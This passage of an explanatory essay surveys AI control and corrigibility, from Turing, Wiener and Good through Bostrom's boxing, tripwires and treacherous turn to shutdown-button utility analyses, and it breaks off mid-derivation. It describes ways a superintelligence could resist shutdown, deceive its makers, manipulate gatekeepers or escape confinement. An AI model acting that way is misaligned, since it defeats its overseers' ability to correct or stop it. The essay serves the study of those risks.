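# Can a superintelligence be controlled, and what would make it safe?

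## The three questions and the terms they use

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. That work includes designing machines, which leads to the idea of the singularity, the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020), a survey of the field, sets out the reasoning. If AI research produces a system about as capable as a person, that system can do AI research too. If it then builds a system more capable than itself, the successor can do the same job better and sooner, and enough rounds of this lead to the singularity.

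A superintelligence could arrive without a singularity if it came slowly, through decades of ordinary engineering with people checking each step. Müller thinks that how hard it would be to control depends to a significant extent on how quickly it emerges. Neither the concept of superintelligence nor that of a singularity settles what goals such a machine would have. Arguments that it would be dangerous rest on the assumption that intelligence and goodness are independent, so that a system could be brilliant and indifferent to people. Müller points out that philosophers in the tradition of Kant have disagreed, expecting greater rationality to bring a better grasp of morality.

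No publicly known system in December 2026 fits the definition of a superintelligence, although AI now does some work that had defeated specialists for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. People cannot yet follow it, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). AI is also speeding up AI research. On 5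 November the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. AI does less well at everyday office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

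### Three linked questions

Could people control a superintelligence? What would it mean to call one safe? And does arguing publicly about safeguards do any good, or does it draw attention and money away from better uses?

The question about control concerns machines and the people who operate them, and its answer depends on what engineers can build and what a very capable system can do. The other two questions, what "safe" means and whether public argument is useful, are about the debate itself. People choose what "safe" means, since no test can reveal it, and their choice has consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundary researchers draw around the field affects which problems get priority and which researchers the public and politicians treat as experts. *AI Safety* (2024) remarks that everyone would like AI to be safe. People can therefore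 agree on the term without agreeing on what it covers, which makes the choice easy to overlook.

Whether public argument is useful depends partly on what else people could be discussing. Much of the argument is about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or have its prospects permanently ruined. Müller argues that this risk is worth discussing even for people who think the singularity is very unlikely, because they might be wrong and the stakes are so high. He also reports the reply that the smaller problems of existing AI systems need the attention more.

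The answers to the three questions depend on one another. If someone concludes that nobody could control a superintelligence, they can no longer define "safe" as "under human control". Either the machine's own aims must be good, or the only safe course is not to build it. They will then see public debate about better safeguards as pointless and debate about whether to build a superintelligence as urgent. Someone who regards control as a hard but ordinary engineering problem will want the debate about safeguards, because it helps decide who pays for the engineering.

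Whether control looks attainable also depends on the definition of "safe". It does if "safe" means that operators can usually halt the system before it does much damage, but control may be out of reach if "safe" means that the system never causes serious harm. And if AI safety covers both biased software and human extinction, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it should, then the complaint that one crowds out the other becomes a dispute about how much of a single field each should take up.

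Beliefs about timing affect all of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems may be less than a year from fully improving themselves. Williams concedes that the skill behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. Readers who find Mowshowitz convincing will probably think a public argument about safeguards is overdue, while those who find the more sceptical possibility plausible have more reason to ask about the downsides of that argument.

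### Control, containment, alignment and safety

Writers use these terms in overlapping ways. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, uses "the control problem" to cover both containing a machine and deactivating it, and treats alignment separately. Müller gives the control problem two senses. The narrow sense is how people could remain in control of a system once it is superintelligent. The wide sense is how to make sure the system turns out well for people, which includes alignment.

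Suppose a city lets an AI manage its power grid. The system forecasts demand, tells power stations how much to generate, opens and closes switches, and decides which districts lose power in a shortage. A company owns it, engineers watch it from a control room, the city council pays for it, and the residents depend on the result. The differences show even if the AI is not a superintelligence.

Control of a machine is the ability to direct, correct and stop it. The engineers direct the grid AI when they tell it to supply hospitals first. They correct it when they change how it plans for heatwaves after it has handled one badly. They stop it when they take the switches back. An engineer can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, she might be able to shut the system down without knowing how to repair the fault that made her do it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence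 (HCAI)* (2026) describes nearly the same capacity, as directing, overseeing, intervening in and overriding what an AI does. It adds that operators need to understand the situation and have the authority to make the final decision.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might endanger civilisation, argues that human intervention requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping or limiting the activity. Putting a person in the control room does not by itself provide any of these. Faults on a power grid can spread in seconds, which may leave an operator no time to respond. An engineer who must approve hundreds of switching plans an hour does not have time to check them properly.

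Something like this pressure already exists in ordinary work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers, so these figures suggest where other workplaces may be heading, not where they are now.

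Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. In a strict version, the grid AI sits on an isolated computer, receives yesterday's readings and has no connection to the switches. It can do little damage there, but it is also nearly useless, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and advice based on yesterday's readings comes too late. A city would more likely compromise. It might let the AI move power between districts but never cut off a hospital, and require an engineer's approval for any large change at a power station. Each extra permission makes the system more useful but removes some of the protection. Unlike correction, containment does not require anyone to understand the machine, which is much of its appeal when that is hard to do.

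Alignment means making a system's own aims match what people intend or value. Here the engineers try to change what the grid AI pursues, so that it would run the grid well even where no barrier stopped it from doing otherwise. What people intend and what they value can differ, and instructions capture both imperfectly. If the council asks for the fewest possible outages, the AI could improve the figures by permanently disconnecting an old district whose wiring causes most of the faults, though that isn't what the council wanted. Müller compares this problem to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

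An aligned system may still be one that nobody can stop. The grid AI might want just what the residents want, steady power and fair treatment in a shortage, and have run the grid well for years, yet no engineer could take back control of the switches. If the residents' wishes changed, or the AI's aims turned out to have been slightly wrong all along, the residents would have no remedy.

Suppose instead that the grid AI always obeys its owner. The owner orders it to put off maintenance all winter to save money and then, during a hard frost, to cut power to a district that is behind on its bills. The residents go cold, but the owner's control is complete by the definition above, because he can direct, correct and stop the machine whenever he likes.

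Safety concerns what happens to people, and control, containment and alignment are possible ways of securing it. As a working definition, a system is safe to the extent that using it does not cause serious harm, whether or not anyone meant the harm. Researchers still dispute whether safety should cover intended harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about such things as its inputs, goals and conditions of use. The owner in the frost intended to cut the power, so a narrow reading of that definition excludes his order. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI's development and deployment as safety research, so their definition would cover the order.

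### Controlling a machine and controlling the future

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that writers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people fail to constrain what an AI does. They distinguish this from losing control of what people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. In this wider sense, control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry.

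On the grid, the two kinds of control can separate without any accident or rebellion, leaving the city in control of the machine but not of its own electricity. Suppose the off switch works perfectly, but over fifteen years the engineers who knew how to balance the grid by hand have retired and the city has trained nobody to replace them. Anyone in the control room can stop the machine at any time, but the city will go dark when they do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and yet have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

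Another city might be in the reverse position. Its engineers cannot follow the AI's decisions in detail, let alone correct them, but the city keeps spare generators and a crew that practises running the grid by hand every few months. It has poor control of the AI but fairly good control of its own power supply.

People can also lose control without a machine gaining any. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption alone is enough. An AI running a city's power grid could have no goals of its own and still fail so erratically that neither people nor the AI effectively controlled the power supply. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that systems far below superintelligence can already cause people to lose some control.

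They add that one must always ask who is in control, and at what level. During the frost, the owner had control but the residents did not. The engineers might control every switch while the council above them can no longer make its own energy policy, because every option it considers comes from the AI's forecasts. Humanity as a whole could lose control in a similar way. Each company might keep its own machines perfectly obedient while competition among the companies leads to a future that no one chose and no single company could change.

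## Early ideas for controlling a superior machine (1951–2014)

### Turing, Wiener and Good

People were already discussing how to control machines cleverer than themselves when only a handful of computers existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. He took this idea from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another 1951 remark, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing thought that even if people could do this, they should feel greatly humbled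 as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that an off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, from which people inferred that its makers could always step in. He cited a program that played draughts on IBM computers. It kept a record of past games and periodically worked out which weighting of factors, such as the number and mobility of the pieces, best matched the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen all the factors but could not foresee its strategy.

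Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, given long enough, but he worried that a machine may finish its task before they understand it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory who sets it to maximise production may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A fast machine and a slow flow of information are enough to cause this problem, even without superintelligence. Wiener expected the human brain to stay superior at some level of reasoning for a long time.

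Wiener also thought that a learning machine trained on war games could win on points while the nation is destroyed. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make certain that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". The less people can correct a machine, the more its aims have to be right from the start, and most later proposals can be placed somewhere along this tradeoff.

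Wiener also doubted that anyone could have a perfect servant. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that these qualities are not completely compatible, as clever Greek slaves with less intelligent Roman masters must often have shown. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a Greek philosopher had his own interests before he was enslaved, whereas people disagree about whether a machine would have any.

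I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more hopeful, though he proposed a different remedy each time he returned to the subject. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought this might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the world should eventually have a single such machine, run by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to merge. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

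*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the most famous of these early works, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence, would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better machines. The first one would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that people who quote the passage almost always omit this condition. The claim depends on the condition, which is close to circular because people who ask a machine how to control it must already trust it to answer honestly, and if they can trust it that far, they have largely succeeded in controlling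 it. Good did not explain what would make the machine docile.

### Confinement from Vinge to Chalmers

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and posed a threat, but he disagreed with Vinge about control. He thought that people could surround the machines with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use it safely.

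Vinge used an analogy to argue against relying on physical barriers. A person is confined to a house and can communicate only through a narrow channel with masters who think a million times more slowly, so a minute for the masters feels like nearly two years to the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over what felt like years, the prisoner could offer helpful advice that would incidentally lead to release. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would differ more profoundly, since a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight.

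The analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on what the prisoner tells them. Masters who ignored all the advice would be much harder to influence, though they would have little reason to keep the prisoner.

Vinge made an economic argument against controlling a machine with built-in rules like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition between people would favour the more dangerous model. A well-behaved machine could still be technically possible under this argument. The argument also depends on no authority being able to keep the unrestricted version off the market. Vinge believed that none could, because the advantages of automation are so large that a ban in one place only ensures that someone else develops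 it first.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to keep confinement useful despite such doubts. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, records that he expected superhuman AI to come from simulated evolution, and that he thought this was also the safest route because it could take place in a virtual world that people created and monitored. His rules were to build AI only in simulated worlds, provide no way out of them, allow no outside input and go slowly. In 2010 he published a fuller treatment that distinguishes internal constraints, on how the AI works, from external constraints, on its relations with people.

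The simplest internal constraint is to build systems that answer questions or carry out set tasks and have no goals of their own. Chalmers considered this a useful first step that would not last, since somebody would eventually build systems with goals. The alternative is to constrain the goals, and how far developers can do this depends on how they create the system. A programmer who writes an AI's goals directly can choose them. If the system learns or evolves, its makers can influence only the starting point, the procedure and what it rewards. A system that evolved by maximising its own reproduction is not especially likely to defer to another species. An AI made by copying a human brain would at least begin with human values, which have familiar faults.

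Even if the first machines have good values, later ones may not, because the values could change each time one generation builds the next. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which saving the world required building a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values quite right. A machine could also be dangerous without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run. He suggested giving early systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing another. He thought this was far from foolproof but would probably improve the chances of a good outcome.

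Chalmers's external constraint was the "leakproof singularity", a virtual world from which nothing can escape, but he argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them in some way. They must at least observe it, which lets information pass from its world into theirs, and that information can influence their decision about whether to give the system more access. To prevent that, they would also have to stop information leaking in, so that the system knew nothing about human beings. But people designed its world, and a sufficiently intelligent system might infer a good deal about them from the design. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world almost certainly would.

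It is very hard to deny that nobody can use a system from which nothing leaks. But the claim that any leak would be enough for a superintelligence is a conjecture about how far people can be influenced, and Chalmers supported it with plausible reasoning but no measurements. He still recommended keeping early, less capable systems in virtual worlds, which he considered almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. If people disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down and work on something else. Switching it off might be unacceptable, because Chalmers thought that would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious.

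### Machines that only answer questions

If every useful system must let something out, one response is to build an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and judged it safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasons on both sides.

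Confinement removes some dangers outright. A machine without limbs, tools or a factory cannot build anything, and simple physical barriers are well understood. An oracle's job is also much easier to specify than an independent AI's. Libertarians, communists and utilitarians would each want a powerful independent AI to hold their own values, and would disagree about whether the others' machines were safe. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays where it is and answers accurately.

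The remaining dangers come from the oracle's answers. People might follow bad advice, build something whose design they did not fully understand, or depend on the oracle so heavily that they dared not turn it off. They might also agree to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in five role-played trials and persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three of them. This is slight evidence that people are fallible guards.

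*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* therefore adds further precautions, such as restricting the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so a hundred replies carry at most roughly as much as twenty typed characters. That leaves the oracle very little room to persuade anyone or to explain a new medicine. Restricting the oracle's input is less promising, because nobody can calculate how much a superintelligence could infer from the wording of a question.

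Another precaution is to check a random sample of the oracle's answers, chosen only after it has given them so that it cannot prepare for the test. If a thousand randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the checkers can be 95 per cent confident that the overall error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. But the method works only for questions that people could have answered themselves, given time, and a superintelligence is most needed for harder ones. A low error rate also does little to rule out a single false answer on the one occasion when it matters.

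A third idea is to put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would succeed only if they all told the same one, so the truth becomes the natural answer to give. This works best if the oracles are very different and do not know one another's aims, which may be hard to arrange if one laboratory builds them all by similar methods.

According to the paper, most of the remaining progress is likely to come from shaping the oracle's goals. Rewarding good behaviour is a much easier way to teach a system to behave safely than writing out a formula for its goals, but it is much harder to check what the system has learned from rewards than to check that it follows a formula. Today's leading models are taught the easier way, which makes their goals harder to check.

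Commercial AI has also moved away from oracles, as one would expect from Vinge's point about competition. A system that acts saves more labour than one that advises, so the agents whose working hours Wilmers and colleagues counted at Anthropic carry out tasks themselves.

### Why a machine might work against its makers

All these precautions assume that a machine might pursue something its makers do not want. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the standard defence of this assumption in two theses. One is the orthogonality thesis of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, which states that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This skill can serve any purpose, however much of it a machine has. A superintelligence's only final goal might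 be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

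If the Kantians whom Müller mentions are right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion might bring what Chalmers called a morality explosion. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who plans sensibly except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. A machine might likewise be extremely powerful without being fully rational in some philosopher's sense.

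Sceptics can object that this answer depends on how it defines intelligence. A superintelligence is supposed to surpass people at nearly every kind of mental work, including thinking about which goals are worth having. The defender's best response is that a machine could understand a moral argument without being moved by it, just as some people understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. The defender seems to me to have the stronger case that a clever machine could have bad goals, which means we can't infer that a machine will be good because it is clever. But the thesis gives no reason to expect that the machines people actually build will be bad.

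The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi for as long as possible will calculate more digits if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival. It will also calculate more digits if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. The 2012 paper also lists greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as intermediate goals, since all of them help with almost any project.

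Bostrom credits earlier papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that most people file tax returns, but nobody supposes they have a drive to do it. The thesis matters for control because a machine with these tendencies would have reason to resist being corrected or stopped. Researchers later called a willingness to accept both "corrigibility".

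The argument that a machine would try to preserve itself does not require it to fear death, only to have a goal that it can serve better by continuing to exist. The argument is therefore not answered by the popular reply that the will to survive is a product of evolution and machines did not evolve to fear death. Other objections are stronger. Bostrom's reasoning about survival applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future, so a system whose only goal is to answer the present question well has little reason to protect itself afterwards. A reason to resist can also be outweighed, because resistance may take too many resources or be likely to fail, or because the machine's goal may itself include deferring to people. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its own final goals, for instance to make its promises credible to others. The thesis is most convincing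 for a capable planner with a fixed and far-reaching goal, and much less so for other kinds of system.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that makers who watch how a machine behaves before trusting it could be badly misled. Suppose the machine has aims its makers would reject, and it understands its situation. While it is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would lead them to alter it or shut it down, which would frustrate those aims. Once it is strong enough that they can no longer stop it, it loses that reason and may stop behaving well, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

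Suppose, for example, that a system's makers think it is 60 per cent likely to be aligned, 30 per cent likely to be openly bad, and 10 per cent likely to be bad and hiding it perfectly. If it passes a test that any openly bad system would fail, the chance that it is aligned rises to 86 per cent, but the chance that it is bad and hiding it also rises, to 14 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not change these probabilities, because aligned systems and bad systems that hide it perfectly always pass.

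Sceptics can doubt that a deceptive system would hide its aims perfectly. If it revealed itself in half of all tests, and the tests were independent, five clean results would reduce the chance of deception to about half of one per cent. Early systems would presumably deceive clumsily, so their makers might catch some of them and learn what to look for. Sceptics can also ask where the hidden aims come from, since the training that makes a system behave well may also shape its aims. A defender of Bostrom can answer that tests are rarely independent, because a trick that works on one may work on the next, and that a method of catching clumsy liars may leave only the skilled ones. The treacherous turn is therefore a reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of safety, but it does not show that deception is likely.

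### Bostrom's two families of control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. In a commentary published by the think tank IEET, the legal philosopher John Danaher explains that Bostrom wants either kind in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system might have a decisive strategic advantage and could be too late to constrain.

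Boxing is Bostrom's name for containment. It can be physical, for example isolating a computer from every network, or informational, for example restricting what it may tell its engineers. Boxing assumes that the engineers have found every channel through which the system could exert influence, and that the people using the permitted channels will resist that influence. Bostrom did not expect boxing to last against a superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out." The later essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* explains the worry: such a system's possible strategies would be too varied and sophisticated for people to block them all.

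Incentive methods put the system in a situation where behaving well serves its own goals. Its makers might control a reward that it wants, or it might operate alongside other AIs of similar strength, under laws that all of them have reason to uphold. Another version relies on the system suspecting that it is inside a simulation whose creators reward cooperation. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values, just as people can live peacefully beside neighbours whose values they dislike. Chalmers replied that a system far more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Both can be right, because Hanson's arrangement depends on a balance of power and Chalmers describes what happens without one. Likewise, controlling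 a reward fails once the system can take the reward for itself.

Stunting means limiting the system's abilities, for example by running it on slow hardware or keeping information from it. Its makers must limit it enough to be protected without making it useless, and they have no tested scale for judging how much ability is too much. Withholding information may also achieve less than they hope, because an intelligent system can infer a lot from a few facts.

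Tripwires are automatic checks that shut a system down when they detect signs of danger, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network or an unexpected jump in ability. On the city power grid, a tripwire might return control of the switches to the engineers whenever the AI tried to cut off a hospital. A tripwire has to respond before the system can do serious harm, and it has to check for the right signs, which is difficult if the system can conceal what it is doing. It also depends on how people respond to the alarm, since a company in a hurry might make a small change and restart the system.

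*Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly stall a superintelligence without letting anyone use it fully. Someone less careful could then overtake the cautious project with an unrestricted system. The notes say this may be too pessimistic. Still, this difficulty explains why an argument map of the book from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) attributes to Bostrom the view that only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover. Danaher discusses motivation selection methods in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014).

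Direct specification means writing down the rules a machine must follow or the goal it must pursue. It assumes that the machine's makers know what they want and can express it without gaps. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of the usual result. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which a machine told to make people happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Adding a rule against electrodes would prevent that case but not the ones nobody has thought of.

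Domesticity means giving the machine modest aims, so that it has no interest in affecting much of the world. An oracle that wants only to answer the current question would be domestic. This approach assumes that someone can define a small effect precisely. This is hard because every action has endless trivial consequences, such as moving the air, and the definition must ignore those while still counting a trivial-looking action that leads to a disaster. A machine with a modest aim could also pursue it by drastic means if it decides that it needs far more computing power to be sure of its answer.

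With indirect normativity, the makers describe a way of working out the right values and leave the machine to apply it. They might, for instance, tell it to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea that Yudkowsky developed as coherent extrapolated volition. The makers no longer have to settle every moral question in advance, but they must still describe the procedure correctly, decide whose wishes count, and decide what to do if people would still disagree. A mistake in any of these could affect everything the machine does.

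Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human one, and makes it more intelligent, so nobody has to write its values down. But this assumes that the values survive the process, and Bostrom had warned in 2012 that copying a brain into a computer, or enhancing it afterwards, could easily corrupt them. Many decent people have also behaved badly once they had great power. The method also doesn't help companies that build AI from scratch, as the leading ones do.

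Engineers can combine these methods, as in an oracle kept in a box with tripwires. How good the combination must be depends on how quickly AI improves. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on implausible assumptions about growth. As a field advances, new ideas become harder to find, and a single slow step, such as a physical experiment, can hold back all the others. The rough doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI can hasten its own development, but it is far short of the rapid climb to many times human intelligence that Thorstad disputes. If that climb takes decades, a box or tripwire that only delays trouble gives engineers time to find and correct a faulty motive, but if it takes months, they may have to get the motive right the first time.

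## Would a machine let itself be switched off? (2015–2026)

People do not have to get a machine's motives right the first time if they can correct it later, but the machine has to let them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful system with no incentive to resist correction. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

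Those reasons come from instrumental convergence, since a machine can usually serve its goal better if it keeps running and keeps that goal. Soares and colleagues point out that even if a machine learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it will still judge changing its goal by the one it has now, and by that standard the change is bad. It then has a reason to hide the mismatch from them.

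*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a machine that resists being switched off to an employee who ignores criticism and is crafty enough to block every attempt to dismiss him, through legal technicalities or by manipulating people. Engineers can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. It becomes harder when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building other machines that have no button.

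### Why rewarding obedience fails

A corrigible machine, as Soares and colleagues define it, at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other machines. To get something they could analyse mathematically, they narrowed the problem to a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes and whose average score the machine tries to maximise, that would meet five conditions:

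1. The machine shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design is to reward the machine for shutting down when told to. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 to it, there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and it receives a reward *r* for shutting down if they do. If it does not interfere, it can expect 5 + *r*/2. If it could give up 1 unit of the value of its work to make sure nobody presses the button, it would get 9 for certain, which is better than not interfering whenever *r* is below 8. If it could instead make sure somebody presses the button, it would get *r* for certain,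 which is better whenever *r* is above 10.

A reward between 8 and 10 avoids both problems here, but the safe range shrinks as the machine loses less by interfering. If it loses only 0.1 by blocking the button, the reward has to lie between 9.8 and 10. A machine that could influence people with almost no loss to itself would need a reward almost exactly equal to the value of carrying on, and that value changes all the time. Soares and colleagues give the example of a machine that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery, which gives it a new reason to stay on.

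They proved in general that too small a reward for being shut down gives the machine an incentive to prevent the shutdown, and too large a reward gives it an incentive to cause one. If the reward is too large and the machine can't reach its own button, it might do damage on purpose so that people press it. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no unusual assumptions about machines.

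Penalties for deception do not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues argue that a machine with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways to do so that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They think building a system that runs such a search is already a mistake, even if the programmers expect it to find nothing. They compare adding a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

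In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had already suggested a more careful way to balance the reward. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but an AI indifferent to the explosion would not.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, pressing the button adjusts the machine's score so that, whatever the machine does beforehand, its expected score is the same whether or not someone presses the button. They proved that such a machine shuts down when told to and won't give up any of its normal work merely to change the chance of a shutdown. But it fails in two other ways.

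Suppose the machine is writing software to control heavy equipment on a building site, and making the equipment respond to the shutdown button would take an extra minute. The machine will not spend that minute. If someone presses the button and the equipment keeps running, the outcome scores badly, but the compensation cancels the loss in advance. So the machine has no reason to make even a small effort to ensure that whatever it builds will stop, which violates the fourth condition.

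The other failure involves a coin toss. Suppose heads is worth 10 to the machine and tails is worth nothing, so it expects 5 if it simply watches. Because of the compensation, it chooses actions as though the button will stay unpressed. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The machine therefore scores this plan at 10 and builds the arm, although heads is no more likely than before. In a more serious setting, a machine might arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes and take wild gambles in the meantime.

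Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They considered the building-site problem harder, because it is caused by the compensation that is central to the method. They concluded that no known solution met all five conditions, and that meeting them might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

### The off-switch game

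The machines in these examples know exactly what they are trying to maximise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

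Let U be the value of the action to the human, with switching off counted as 0. The robot does not know U but has beliefs about how likely each value is. If it acts immediately, the expected value is E[U], the average of U weighted by those beliefs. Suppose the human knows U and never makes a mistake. If the robot waits, she will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. The result is the larger of U and 0, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)].

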